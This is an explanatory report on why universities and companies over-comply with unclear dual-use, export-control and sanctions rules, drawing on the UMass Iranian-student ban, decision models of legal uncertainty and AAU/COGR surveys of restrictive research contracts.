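# Over-compliance by universities and firms under unclear dual-use rules

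## Dual-use rules and the offices that apply them

Governments use dual-use rules to control who may receive goods, software and knowledge that have both peaceful and harmful uses, often military ones. An encryption program or a fast computer, for example, can serve a hospital or a weapons programme. Universities and companies do much of the daily work of applying the rules, and their staff sometimes refuse projects, people or partners that the rules allow.

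In February 2015 the University of Massachusetts Amherst announced that it would no longer admit Iranian nationals to certain science and engineering programmes. The Christian Science Monitor's *Facebook diplomacy* lists them, including chemical, electrical and mechanical engineering, physics, chemistry, microbiology and polymer science. The university cited a 2012 sanctions statute that requires the State Department to deny visas to Iranians who plan to study for careers in Iran's oil, gas or nuclear sectors. That duty falls on the State Department, and microbiology has little to do with those sectors. But the government had refused re-entry to an Iranian graduate researcher the previous December, and Michael Malone, the vice chancellor for research, told a reporter that the university did not want to risk breaking rules that carry significant civil and criminal penalties. A State Department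 diplomat told the same newspaper that American law does not prohibit qualified Iranians from coming to study science and engineering. The Los Angeles Times, in *UMass reverses itself and will admit Iranians to science grad programs* (2015), reported the end of the ban on 18 February, less than two weeks after the announcement. The university replaced it with individual study plans.

Strictly speaking this was a sanctions law and not a dual-use rule. The same university offices usually handle both.

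### A test for over-compliance

Over-compliance means refusing or restricting conduct that a rule, correctly read, permits, because the institution fears the rule's reach or its penalties. A case counts when all of the following hold:

1. The conduct was lawful.
2. The institution refused or restricted it.
3. The reason was doubt about the rule, or fear of its penalty.

Few cases are as clear as the Massachusetts ban, which easily passes the test because a regulator answered the legal question publicly and a university officer gave the reason on the record.

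Most writing about over-compliance concerns economic sanctions and defines the term more loosely. Verdier (2023), in *Sanctions Overcompliance*, counts any otherwise desirable transaction that a market participant forgoes beyond what the law requires, whatever the motive. Douhan (2022), writing as the UN's special rapporteur on unilateral sanctions in *Secondary sanctions, civil and criminal penalties for circumvention of sanctions regimes*, includes restraint that protects a reputation or saves compliance costs. Her later wording, quoted in Opinio Juris' *Balancing Sanctions and Human Rights* (2025), gives more prominence to the fear of penalties for inadvertent violations, which brings it closer to the test above.

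The narrower test is useful because the remedy depends on the motive. Clear guidance changed the decision in Massachusetts, but it would have had little effect on companies that left Russia after the 2022 invasion to avoid being associated with the country. Verdier cites a count of over 1,200 departures and thinks many were for reputational reasons.

Refusing work on principle is not over-compliance either. In 2006 MIT turned down a $6.9 million Army grant to study chemical agents, arguing that the work was fundamental research and had to be shared to be of value. The Army backed down, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Universities Balking at Federal Contract Secrecy Provisions* (2006). MIT objected to a restriction, which is nearly the opposite of over-complying with one. A university that drops a partner on good evidence that the partner passes results to a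 weapons programme is not over-complying either, even if the law would have allowed the partnership to continue, because it is responding to a real danger. The same is true of a small college that declines controlled work simply because it cannot pay for the paperwork.

Universities have mixed motives for avoiding restricted research. The Association of University Export Control Officers (AUECO) describes universities that by default accept only research they can publish openly. AUECO's *Frequently Asked Questions about Export Controls at a University* lists the benefits as lower regulatory risk and lower compliance costs. Such a policy looks like over-compliance if the university adopted it to reduce risk, but not if it did so to reduce costs, and the university may not know which motive was decisive.

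It can be just as hard to tell what is lawful. Verdier objects that the idea of over-compliance assumes a clear line between what is prohibited and what is permitted, while compliance staff work with little time, incomplete facts and broad judgements of risk. A finding of over-compliance therefore often relies on an answer the office did not have when it decided. The term "over-compliance" is not necessarily a criticism, either. Verdier argues that policymakers sometimes have good reason to leave a rule vague, since a precise line can also help people evade it.

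### Who decides in a university

Two terms from American export law recur throughout this report. A deemed export is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States, which the law treats as an export to that person's home country. Permanent residents do not count as foreign nationals for this purpose. A professor can make a deemed export by showing a foreign student a manual that contains controlled technology. Fundamental research is basic or applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, and which they have not agreed to keep secret for commercial or national security reasons. The controls largely do not apply to it, with exceptions discussed later in the export control cases. Both definitions follow *Export Controls* (2020), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress.

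Suppose an engineering professor wants to build an instrument around a controlled infrared sensor, with a doctoral student from India and a partner laboratory in Germany. The University of Iowa's *Export Control Compliance Program Manual* (2024) describes the steps such a proposal would go through there.

Iowa expects the investigator to make the first judgment, before research begins, about whether a project raises an export control issue, reasoning that nobody understands the work better. Engineering counts as a high-risk field, and collaboration with foreign colleagues is itself a reason to check. An investigator who finds this daunting can leave a foreign student off the project or never write the proposal.

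At Iowa, the contracts office then makes an initial export control assessment of every project with outside funding. Its staff look for terms that restrict publication or bar foreign participants, because a project with such terms can lose its status as fundamental research. They try to negotiate the terms away. If they fail, or if the professor has flagged a problem, they hold the proposal and pass it to an export control officer.

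The export control officer checks the sensor against the control lists and the German laboratory against lists of restricted parties. If the sensor needs a licence, the university can keep some or all international students and postdocs away from it, apply for the licence, or settle for an inferior instrument, according to the National Academies' *Optimizing the Nation's Investment in Academic Research* (2016). A major research university may own 100,000 or more pieces of equipment and buy thousands more each year, so these decisions are routine. The officer can also help the professor write a technology control plan, which sets out who may see the controlled items and how the laboratory will keep them from everyone else.

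An "empowered official", a senior employee who signs licence applications, has formal power to stop the project. At Iowa this official may stop any export-controlled activity that "may be in violation" of the law, which includes doubtful conduct as well as plainly unlawful conduct. In the federal arms export regulations, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Empowered official* (2022) requires that the official understand the criminal and civil liability for violations and be free to refuse to sign without adverse consequences. The section contains no similar protection for an official who signs in good faith and turns out to be wrong.

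A project on a pathogen, unlike a sensor project, would go to the biosafety committee. Such committees review experiments with recombinant DNA and hazardous organisms, and work that requires their approval cannot begin until they give it. Iowa has another committee for dual-use research of concern (DURC), meaning life sciences research whose results someone could directly misuse to cause serious harm. The export control officers sit on it as advisers.

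Under Iowa's scheme, the university's lawyers advise and can bring in outside specialists, but they have no formal veto. Few administrators, though, would lightly go against a lawyer's written advice. The vice president for research makes the final decision on whether Iowa accepts a grant that comes with restrictions.

The funder can decline the project or attach terms that the university will not accept, and its staff may be as unsure of the law as the university is. *Examples of University Problems* (2001), a collection of such cases from the Council on Governmental Relations (COGR), an association of research universities, describes a NASA project officer who hesitated to let an American scientist travel abroad to get a foreign collaborator back on track. The university could not assure the scientist that the trip needed no licence. Nearly two decades later, the Defense Department acknowledged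 to GAO that some of its officials interpreted the regulations on fundamental research inconsistently.

Many people on this route can stop or delay the professor's project, but almost none of them can approve it on behalf of the others.

### Who decides in a firm

Companies have a shorter review process for their products. Engineers describe the product, trade compliance staff compare it with the control lists and check the customer, and lawyers review the doubtful cases. Any of them can hold up a sale. Like a university, a company that applies for an arms export licence needs an empowered official who is free to refuse to sign the application.

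Company researchers typically need clearance from a manager, and perhaps a lawyer, to publish a paper. GAO notes that corporate research can also qualify as fundamental research under the Commerce Department's rules, so export law need not prevent publication. But a firm is free to withhold a paper for commercial reasons, and outsiders can rarely tell whether it is protecting a trade secret or worried about the law.

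### Lists, thresholds and consequences

How much doubt reaches these offices depends partly on how the rule-makers drew the line. They have three main ways of doing it.

Agencies can draw up lists of items or of parties. The Commerce Control List covers dual-use items, and the US Munitions List covers military ones. The Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign organisations that may not receive controlled goods or technology without a licence, and the Pentagon's Section 1286 list names foreign institutions that it considers a risk to research it funds. The export control statute, as published on govinfo, provides for lists of items and of foreign persons, and for guidance that academic institutions can follow.

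Checking a name against a sanctions list is quick, but working out which dealings are allowed with a listed person's organization can be hard. In March 2022 the US Treasury blacklisted the chief executive of Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, while the bank itself faced only narrower sanctions. Verdier explains that because a chief executive has authority over nearly everything a company does, it became unclear which dealings with the bank were still open to Americans.

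Some rules instead set a measurable threshold. American encryption controls, for instance, depend in part on whether a symmetric key is longer than 56 bits, which an engineer can check without a lawyer. But a threshold may not reflect how dangerous a product is, and a figure that once identified military equipment may later describe a telephone. Rule-makers therefore combine thresholds with other methods, and many entries on the Commerce Control List include such numbers.

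A rule can also draw the line according to the consequences of the work. The federal definition of DURC, as reproduced in the Association of American Universities' *Science and Security Resource Document* (2024), covers life sciences research that one can reasonably anticipate will yield knowledge or products that someone could directly misapply to pose a significant threat to public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. Such a definition can cover dangers that nobody thought to list. But committees applying it must predict what others might do with results that do not exist yet, and two careful committees may well disagree. This kind of rule seems the most likely to produce over-compliance, though the Massachusetts ban shows that a statute naming specific fields of study can produce it too.

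### Why over-compliance is hard to count

Refused projects leave few records, and there is no record at all when a professor never writes the proposal. The National Academies concluded that researchers, and sometimes their administrations, had given up projects to avoid the complexity and delay of licensing, but conceded in the same passage that this was "difficult to document".

One of the few counts comes from a survey of 20 research universities that AAU (2008) and COGR ran together in 2007/2008. It covered "troublesome clauses" in research awards, mostly limits on publication or on foreign participants. In COGR's tally, 16 cases, about 9 per cent of the total, had ended in rejection, 38 in acceptance of the clause as proposed and 84 in acceptable new language, with 42 still pending. The rejection rate is a poor measure of over-compliance, because some rejections may have been stands on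 principle like MIT's, and some of the accepted clauses may have restricted work that the law left free. The survey also could not cover projects abandoned before there was a contract.

Those who do report cases often have a stake in the matter. AAU and COGR represent the universities that the clauses burdened. Douhan regards the sanctions themselves as legally dubious, and the governments that answered her call for evidence were those of Belarus, Cuba, Iran, Russia, Syria and Zimbabwe. She adds that people sometimes shared specific cases with her only informally. This doesn't make the reports false, but they are a poor basis for estimating how common the practice is.

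Verdier describes "covert compliance", in which European companies comply with American sanctions even though European law forbids it. The companies therefore attribute their withdrawal to reputation or money-laundering risk, so sorting cases by stated motive would misclassify them.

The Massachusetts ban received national press coverage, but there is no agreed count of similar bans at other universities. The Los Angeles Times described the university as one of a handful with such bans. Behnam Taebi, who had been a plaintiff against a similar Dutch government ban, wrote in the Belfer Center's *Don't Ban Students Based on Nationality* that no other American university seemed to have read the 2012 sanctions that way. The newspaper and Taebi may be counting different things, and neither gives a list.

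### Why a ban on superintelligence raises the question

A ban on developing superintelligence, such as some have proposed, would create a similar problem for compliance offices. Superintelligence here means AI that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built such a system, so a regulator could not list it the way the Commerce Department lists sensors. The ban would probably have to rely on a measurable proxy, such as the computing power used to train a model, or on a forecast of where a project leads. University laboratories and companies use much the same methods and hardware for translation, drug design and research on making AI safer. If their compliance offices read a ban as broadly as Massachusetts read the Iran statute, they would refuse work that the drafters meant to allow. Some supporters of a ban might accept that as a margin of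 safety, but the burden would fall partly on researchers who were never trying to build superintelligence.

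## Why an institution may stop short of the legal line

A university can have sound reasons for refusing lawful work. If it does not know exactly where the legal line is, and crossing it would be expensive, its best course may be to stop some distance short of it. Richard Craswell and John Calfee, two American writers on law and economics, developed this argument in the 1980s with fields such as accident law and antitrust in mind. In their model, an unclear rule can also lead people to ignore it.

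### The model

Craswell and Calfee make the argument in *Some Effects of Uncertainty on Compliance with Legal Standards* (1984) and *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986). *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985), their working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, gives the full algebra.

An actor decides how far to take some activity. Call the level x. Going further brings the actor more benefit, B(x), and imposes more cost on other people. The actor must choose x before a court or agency settles where the line is, but has a rough idea how likely each possible line is. That gives F(x), the chance that the authority will judge x to be over the line, which rises with x. If the penalty is a fixed amount D, the actor picks the x that maximises

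B(x) − D × F(x).

An actor that behaves slightly more cautiously loses some benefit but lowers its chance of paying the penalty D. It will keep becoming more cautious as long as the saving in expected penalties exceeds the lost benefit, even if it stops short of where the legal line most probably lies. But uncertainty also weakens the rule, because some violators who would certainly have paid under a known line escape when the authority draws the line more leniently than expected.

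Calfee and Craswell spend most of their paper on a penalty equal to the whole harm done, L(x), as in an accident case. They look at the level x* that is best for society, where one more unit of activity brings exactly as much benefit as harm, and ask whether the actor would want to move from there. The actor's gain from going one unit further is

[1 − F(x*)] × L′(x*) − F′(x*) × L(x*),

where L′ and F′ are the rates at which harm and the chance of liability rise with x. The left-hand part is the added harm that the actor expects to get away with. The right-hand part is the added chance of having to pay for all the harm at once. If the difference is negative the actor stops short of x*, and if it is positive the actor goes too far. Nothing in the formula fixes the sign, and courts need not lean either way for the distortion to appear. Calfee and Craswell show that over-compliance can be quite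 likely even when errors in either direction are equally probable. Risk aversion makes it more likely still.

They measure compliance against what is best for society rather than what the law permits. The two standards are the same only if lawmakers set the legal limit at the point that is best for society.

Uncertainty about the rules can cause over-compliance only if the penalty jumps at the legal line, so that even a slight breach is costly. If violators pay only for the harm beyond the permitted amount, the penalty for a slight breach is close to zero. This removes the incentive to stop short of the line, so uncertainty can only produce under-compliance.

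### An illustrative example

Suppose a university ranks 100 possible projects from plainly lawful to plainly forbidden and approves them in order until it decides to stop. It gains 1 from each project it approves and loses D once if it has gone past the legal line. It is unsure where the line falls, and its estimate follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution centered just after project 50. The figures are invented.

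If D is 100 and the line is known, the university approves 50 projects. If the line is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 10, the university stops near 33. At that point, one more project adds 1 to the benefit and about one percentage point to the chance of losing 100, so the added benefit and expected loss balance. For some way beyond that point, each project adds more expected loss than benefit. The university therefore turns away about 17 projects that are probably lawful. With a standard deviation of only 2, it stops near 45.

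If the penalty is 60 instead, a university that knows the line still obeys, because stopping at 50 leaves it with 50, while approving everything leaves it with 100 minus 60, or 40. If the line is uncertain, with a spread of 10, the university's best cautious choice is about 37 projects, worth about 31 after subtracting the expected penalty. Approving everything still leaves it with 40, so it does better by ignoring the rule.

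| Penalty | Spread | Best cautious stopping point | Net benefit there | Net benefit of approving all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | none | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 100 | 2 | 45 | 44 | 0 |
| 100 | 10 | 33 | 29 | 0 |
| 60 | none | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| 60 | 2 | 46 | 45 | 40 |
| 60 | 10 | 37 | 31 | 40 |

It is worth being clear about why the university gives up on the rule in the last row. It does not expect to escape, since a university that approves all 100 projects is practically certain to pay. Caution has simply become too expensive. Escape matters when the doubt is much wider. With a spread of 40 and a penalty of 100, a university that approves everything has about one chance in ten of getting away with it, and holding back a project never saves quite as much in expected penalties as the project is worth. The penalty that stopped the university at 33 then no longer restrains it at all. (So wide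 a curve is artificial, because it gives even an idle university a one in ten chance of a penalty.)

With a spread of 10, no fixed penalty makes this university stop at 50. If the penalty is below about 70, the university approves everything, and if it is higher, the university stops at 36 or earlier. Calfee and Craswell find that when the penalty covers the full harm and people are already stopping short, the right correction is to reduce it, even though the standard advice is to raise penalties when violators often escape. An agency could also announce a looser line than it wants people to observe, but Calfee and Craswell concede that very little is known about how a change in wording shifts people's expectations.

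One objection to the whole approach is that the actor in the model cannot ask the regulator what is allowed. A real university can apply for a licence or write to the agency, and clear guidance did help to end the Massachusetts ban. Baker and Raskolnikov (2017), in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, find that risk-neutral actors even benefit from legal uncertainty if they act only with advance approval from a cautious regulator. Presumably this is because asking offers a chance of a favourable answer with no risk of a penalty. Asking is not much help, however, if the answer arrives after the grant deadline.

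Baker and Raskolnikov think a small increase in uncertainty only slightly changes the behaviour of actors who must decide alone, and could push it either way, but causes those actors a larger loss. They use this to explain why big corporations lobby agencies for clear rules and will accept less favourable ones to get them. *Probabilistic Compliance*, an article in the Yale Journal on Regulation, goes further and argues that lower uncertainty tends to produce more compliant positions. On that view, clearer rules mainly restrain people who would otherwise have gone too far.

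Which way an institution goes is therefore an empirical question. A research university that depends on federal money has a lot to lose, so it seems much more likely to stop at 33 than to approve everything. An individual researcher at the same university who expects no audit and finds the paperwork baffling may well do the opposite.

### Who bears the risk and who bears the loss

In the model, the same actor receives the benefit and bears the penalty, but in a university these fall on different people. The researcher and the field lose most when a project is stopped, while the officer who approved the project has to answer for a violation.

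Suppose the officer in the example feels the whole penalty but only a tenth of the benefit of each project. The officer will then stop near 23, just as the university would if the penalty were 1,000 instead of 100. This caution comes from the officer's different stake in the result, not from confusion about the law, a different estimate of the line, or carelessness about research.

After a violation comes to light, people tend to think it was easy to foresee, which exposes the officer to more blame. An officer who expects this has a reason to be careful even about remote risks. If a project never goes ahead, there is no comparable event to review.

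The split may not be this lopsided. Professors complain, and some bring in large grants. At Iowa, the vice president for research, who presumably wants the research to happen, makes the final decision on restricted awards. The loss can also be visible, as it was with the Massachusetts ban. A quiet decision to leave one student off one project is much easier to overlook, so the argument about blame applies best to small refusals. Accountability can also improve decisions. Psychological research that Langevoort and Rasmussen review, in work on lawyers described below, suggests that people who expect to be evaluated search more carefully and are less prone to overconfidence, though they may also give too much weight to minor evidence.

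A single project can put much more than its own budget at risk, because an agency may respond to a violation by cutting off other funding. The 2025 American policy on dangerous gain-of-function research (work that makes a biological agent more dangerous and could have significant consequences for society) provides for funding bans of up to five years. A university with hundreds of grants may therefore treat a modest project as a threat to all of them. In the example, this multiplies D while the project's benefit stays at 1.

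The formula should use the penalty that the agency is likely to impose rather than the maximum, since agencies often have milder options. If an honest mistake near the line usually leads to a warning, the jump in penalty at the line that drives over-compliance is small. An office that still plans for the worst case is misjudging the penalty, and better information about past enforcement might be enough to correct this. It is hard to tell from outside whether offices do plan for the worst case.

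Regulators do not normally reward extra caution. Baker and Raskolnikov note in their summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2017) that the sanction is the same whether a firm barely cleared the threshold or took an unassailable position. There are exceptions. The Pentagon, for example, praises institutions that exceed minimum compliance, which gives an officer a reason to stop short of the legal line even when it is clear.

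### Whether lawyers overstate the risk

The officer's view of F(x) often comes from a lawyer. If lawyers overstate the chance of a penalty, institutions will stop earlier than the true uncertainty warrants. Langevoort and Rasmussen (1997), in *Skewing the Results*, argue that business lawyers tend to overstate that chance. Their argument is theoretical, and they say they have no data either way.

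One of their two main reasons is that a client notices when a court strikes down a deal the lawyer cleared, but usually never learns that the warnings that stopped a lawful deal were excessive. In their example, a client is 90 per cent confident in a lawyer's accuracy, and the lawyer believes a deal has a 30 per cent chance of legal trouble. If the lawyer reports that figure, the client's confidence falls to 84 per cent if trouble comes and rises to 93 per cent if it does not. If the lawyer instead puts the risk at 40 per cent, confidence falls only to 88 per cent after trouble and rises to 92 per cent without it.

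The gain from exaggeration in this example is small. Averaged over the true odds, the client's confidence ends up at about 90 per cent whichever figure the lawyer gives. The argument therefore depends on Langevoort and Rasmussen's further claim that losing a client hurts a lawyer far more than a slightly better reputation helps. That is plausible for a law firm but less obvious for a university's own lawyer, whose client is unlikely to leave.

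The first reason Langevoort and Rasmussen give is the lawyer's income, though this may not lead to refusals. A lawyer who bills by the hour earns little from telling a client to abandon a plan and more from saying it can go ahead with careful legal help. Langevoort and Rasmussen think in-house lawyers have a similar incentive, since a lawyer who keeps reporting no problems looks unnecessary, while manageable risks justify more staff. In a university, this would tend to produce control plans, extra reviews and training sessions. A project might still end if these requirements lead the professor to give up.

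They also describe how an honest lawyer could overstate a risk. People facing an ambiguous danger tend to dwell on bad outcomes, and just imagining an outcome makes it seem more likely. Most lawyers avoid giving odds and use words such as "unlikely", "uncertain" and "likely". If a lawyer moves up this scale until the word seems strong enough to warn the client, every risk that falls between two words gets the stronger one. Velasco (2025), in a Fordham Law Review essay, suggests that the habit starts earlier, arguing that law school makes the law seem more uncertain than it is.

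Langevoort and Rasmussen take seriously the forces that work against exaggerated legal warnings. A client who sees a rival do the same deal without trouble will start to doubt the lawyer. Clients who know that lawyers exaggerate can discount their advice, although they can't tell which warnings are exaggerated. Lawyers may be overconfident about risks they expect to handle themselves, as studies of litigators have found. Most of a lawyer's past deals will have gone well, which should make the next one look safer. *Probabilistic Compliance* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about the profession as a whole, arguing that the market for legal advice tends to reduce compliance over time.

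The best-known evidence comes from employment law. Edelman, Abraham and Erlanger (1992), in *Professional Construction of Law*, studied the implied contract theory of wrongful discharge, under which American employees can in limited circumstances sue an employer that fires them without good cause. They estimated the actual risk to employers from published cases in six states, compared it with the risk described to employers in personnel and law journals, and found a "striking disparity" between the two.

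This is evidence that professionals can exaggerate a legal threat, but published cases are an incomplete measure of that threat. They omit disputes that the parties settle or drop, which also cost employers money. Journal articles also differ from advice to a particular client, and an author may exaggerate to get attention.

A later study of the same area of law, *The Cost of Wrongful Discharge Laws* by Autor, Donohue and Schwab, compared American states that adopted exceptions to the rule that employers may fire at will with states that did not. It found that the implied contract exception reduced state employment rates by a sizeable 0.8 to 1.7 per cent. The doctrine may have been as costly as the journals claimed, or employers may have hired fewer people because they believed the journals. The employment figures fit both explanations. Over-compliance in universities raises the same difficulty,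 since a drop in activity after a new rule could reflect either the rule's real burden or an exaggerated fear of it.

More recent figures on cautious advice are weaker. FutureCIO's *Overcautious counsel costs enterprises US$17M annually* reports a survey of in-house lawyers by the consultancy Gartner, which puts the value of missed or reduced opportunities at $672,000 per lawyer in a median legal department. The lawyers would have had to estimate the value of deals that never took place.

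Lawyers may also disagree with one another, even if they have no general lean towards caution. Belitz, Engert and Michl model legal uncertainty as random error by judges and advisers in *Do Lawyers Know Uncertainty when They See It?* The model implies that lawyers will often give widely different odds on the same case, and that each lawyer's odds will follow their own view of who should win.

When several people can each stop a project, disagreement among them can produce over-compliance. Suppose the legal line is at 50 and five reviewers estimate it independently, without bias and with a standard deviation of 10. If all five must agree, the most cautious reviewer decides, and the lowest of the five estimates will average about 38. These numbers are invented, like the earlier ones, but the effect doesn't depend on blame or exaggeration. A simple remedy would be to let someone overrule a lone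 objector.

### Copying other institutions

An office that is unsure of the law can look at what other universities do. Theories of organisations already held that professions carry new practices from one employer to another. Edelman and colleagues studied personnel managers and lawyers partly for this reason, and they interpreted their results as support for the idea. Export control officers, who have their own association, are one such profession.

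Copying another institution's policy is often sensible. A small college cannot research every rule, and a large university's policy may reflect better legal advice than the college could buy. Copying also protects the officer who makes the decision, because a bad outcome is easier to defend if the officer followed common practice than if they took a different view alone. Langevoort and Rasmussen expect a similar pattern inside law firms, where colleagues who check each other's advice share the same incentives and may reinforce a cautious reading instead of correcting it.

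An institution can mistake copied policies for independent readings of the law. If twenty universities restrict a kind of partnership, the twenty-first may conclude that the law probably requires it. But if nineteen of them copied the first, all twenty policies rest on a single reading, which may be wrong. If the regulator corrects the mistake, the correction may not reach everyone who copied it.

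Institutions can also copy each other's bolder decisions. A university that sees its rivals continue a partnership without trouble has reason to question its own lawyers' advice, and one that hears that MIT refused a restrictive Army grant may negotiate harder over the terms of its own grants. Not every cautious policy is copied. There is no clear evidence, for example, that the Massachusetts ban spread.

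Similar policies may also have a common cause. Universities that receive the same letter from a funder, or face the same new statute, may adopt similar restrictions in the same month without looking at each other's policies. Dates and wording can help distinguish this from copying. A policy was probably copied if it repeats another university's unusual phrasing, but may not have been if the phrasing comes from the funder's letter.

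## Export controls and fundamental research at American universities

For an American research university, the most important distinction in export control is between fundamental research and other research. A professor can usually share the results of fundamental research with students of any nationality without a licence, but sharing other results with a foreign student, even in a campus laboratory, may be a deemed export.

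### Directive 189 and the two sets of regulations

Universities were resisting federal limits on publication in the early 1980s. A Harvard official told The Harvard Crimson (1984) that the university dealt with them contract by contract, "in a very quiet way". In September 1985 President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189, which made it federal policy to leave the products of fundamental research unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". According to the National Academies, the reasoning was that controls on university research would slow American science so much that they would harm national security overall.

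Under the directive, an agency that needs to control the results of federally funded university research should classify them, and should decide whether to do so before it awards the money. The directive forbids other restrictions "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes", and the export control laws are statutes, so unclassified research can still be subject to export controls. A university therefore needs the exclusion that the Commerce and State Departments wrote into their regulations.

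The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the dual-use regulations. Under BIS's *Part 734*, as it stood in August 2026, technology and software that arise from fundamental research fall outside the regulations if the researchers intend to publish them. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, research intended for publication qualifies even if no journal accepts it.

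The State Department's arms regulations protect research more narrowly than the dual-use rules do. The text, reproduced in Stony Brook University's *Regulatory Definitions of Publicly Available, Public Domain, and Published Overview*, covers only research at accredited institutions of higher learning in the United States. A university loses the protection if it or its researchers accept restrictions on publishing the results, or if the government funds the work and attaches specific controls on access to the results. The dual-use text expressly lets a sponsor check a draft for its own proprietary information or briefly delay a paper to protect a patent. The arms text has no such list, so university offices are less sure of what they may sign.

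### What the exclusion leaves out

The exclusion covers the results of research but not what researchers use to produce them. Controlled technology released to a laboratory for its research stays controlled. A sponsor's confidential data or the repair manual for a controlled instrument may therefore need a licence even when the laboratory will publish all its findings. A prototype shipped to a colleague abroad may also need one. The National Academies add that a university can need a licence even to return a foreign-made instrument to the country it came from.

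A university loses the exclusion mainly by accepting the limits on publication and foreign participants that Iowa's staff look for in contracts. UIDP's *Contract Accord 7* (2019), guidance from an association of universities and companies, warns against the same terms. Other terms have the same effect less obviously. COGR and AAU's *Restrictions on Research Awards* (2008), the full report of their 2007 survey, describes a contract in which NASA expected to own the software that a university was writing. The university could not release the code without the copyright, and its results might not count as publishable if the code was withheld.

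A professor's private promise to a sponsor to restrict publication can be enough for results to lose the fundamental research exclusion. The University of California forbids its employees to agree to such restrictions in any side arrangement, written or verbal. Under the dual-use rules, results regain the exclusion once all the publication restrictions have expired or the parties have removed them.

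### One contract and four ways to respond

The Pentagon's standard "Disclosure of Information" clause, known to contracting staff as the 7000 clause, bars a contractor from releasing any unclassified information about a project without a contracting officer's written approval. The contractor must request approval at least 45 days before the release. The AAU/COGR Task Force's *Restrictions on Research Awards* (2004) discusses a case in which the Defense Department puts this clause into a contract for basic research on remote sensing.

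If the university signs, the work no longer counts as fundamental research. The US Munitions List covers remote sensing satellites, so the university would need a State Department licence before letting a foreign student see the technical data. The professor would need permission to publish.

Most universities negotiate, and some have persuaded the Pentagon to replace the clause with a 30-day period for review and comment. The task force advises universities to set a time limit on the government's review and to confine it to a search for classified information. Of the 74 negotiations from 2003–04 for which the task force has times, 19 ended within a month, 33 took one to three months, 19 took three to six months and three took longer. In the 2007 survey, the average was 67 days. During negotiations, the professor may be unable to hire students for the project, and theses can be delayed.

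According to the task force, applying for a licence takes anywhere from a few weeks to years. A licence would let the foreign students take part but leave the sponsor's veto over publication in place. UIDP says that universities obtain few licences, if any, compared with companies, because they would rather keep the exclusion.

The university can also accept the clause and restrict access to the project under a technology control plan. The burden depends on the project. Two universities told COGR and AAU in 2007 that their agreements required them to use software subject to arms export controls. Both had to write control plans, and one had to develop special computing facilities. In several other cases, universities that accepted restrictions had to exclude graduate students from the work.

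A university that refuses such restrictions loses the award, often after months of negotiation. One university in the first survey had told its industrial partner at the proposal stage that it could accept no limits on publication or on the participation of foreign nationals, but the contract included both. The parties spent seven months agreeing on new publication language, and the Defense Department then announced that no foreign nationals could work on the project. When the task force reported, the university looked increasingly likely to reject the subcontract, which was worth millions of dollars. The task force recorded how long such negotiations took but did not estimate their cost.

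### Two surveys of troublesome clauses

The task force followed 20 universities from August 2003 to February 2004, and COGR and AAU went back to the same 20 in the second half of 2007. The associations chose them for a mix of public and private institutions, regions and engineering strength, so the sample was not random.

| | 2003–04 | 2007–08 |
|---|---|---|
| Clauses analysed | 138 | 180 |
| Limits on publication | 105 | 91 |
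| Limits on foreign nationals | 29 | 26 |
| Clauses naming export controls | not counted separately | 26 |
| Other limits on access or release | 4 | 37 |
| Accepted as proposed | 40 | 38 |
| New language agreed | 60 | 84 |
| Award rejected | 15 | 16 |
| Still pending | 23 | 42 |

(The 2004 report sorts a few clauses differently from one table to the next, so its split by type is approximate.)

Universities rarely refused outright. Excluding pending cases, they rejected about 13 per cent of awards with a troublesome clause in the first survey and 12 per cent in the second. The surveys do not show how common such awards were. The rise from 138 to 180 came from newer kinds of clause, especially those that mentioned export controls, though COGR and AAU concede that part of the rise may reflect better reporting and more practice at spotting restrictions.

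The universities responded very differently to similar clauses. In 2003–04 they accepted the 7000 clause unchanged 18 times, and two universities accounted for 16 of those. All but one of the 20 had a formal policy against publication restrictions, yet six of the 20 accepted other publication clauses as proposed, so at least five must have set their own policy aside. In 2007 one university found a compromise "livable" while another declined an award in similar circumstances. COGR and AAU attribute these differences partly to different levels of understanding, which would mean that some universities had the law wrong. They also point to state laws and campus rules against discrimination by citizenship, which bind only some universities. The survey does not separate the two causes.

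Much of the caution began with sponsors. In the first survey, 77 of the 138 clauses came with Defense Department money passed through companies, compared with 19 in contracts directly from the department. An Air Force clause that requires approval before a foreigner sees export-controlled data appeared 13 times in subcontracts from companies and never in a direct federal award. The companies may have been following their own contracts rather than being overcautious, since both this clause and the 7000 clause require contractors to include similar terms in their subcontracts. The task force wanted agencies to tell companies that they need not include these terms when a university is doing basic research.

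Government staff added restrictions of their own. COGR and AAU write that contracting officers may impose them "for protective reasons, regardless of their appropriateness". In one case, a university had been working under a subcontract for a year when DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, asked that every publication carry a warning that it might contain export-controlled information, although nothing in the subcontract required this.

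The Pentagon responded in June 2008 with a memorandum telling its agencies to leave fundamental research unrestricted, except in rare cases approved by senior leaders. AAU said the survey had helped prompt the memorandum. A second memorandum in 2010 extended the policy to subcontracts and gave contracting officers a test based on budget codes. Under this test, basic research counts as fundamental wherever it takes place, and applied research counts if a university does it on campus. Although this should have settled most cases, UIDP still listed the 7000 clause in 2019 among the terms that could make a university lose the exclusion.

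### The 2004 dispute over laboratory equipment

The surveys dealt with restrictions that universities had noticed and resisted, but in March 2004 federal auditors at the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General raised one that most universities believed did not apply to them. Their report, *Deemed Export Controls May Not Stop the Transfer of Sensitive Technology* (2004), partly concerned foreign students who use controlled equipment. *Export Controls and Universities* (Hardy 2004) set out the auditors' argument and the universities' answer. As a director at COGR, Robert Hardy was a party to the dispute.

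A laboratory may own a fermenter or a fast oscilloscope that is on the Commerce Control List. For some listed items, the regulations also control the technology for using them, so a technician who shows a foreign student how to operate or repair the machine may be releasing controlled technology. The inspector general reasoned that the fundamental research exclusion does not cover these instructions, because they are not a result of the experiment. The student would need a licence even if the laboratory meant to publish everything. BIS agreed, and said this had always been the correct reading.

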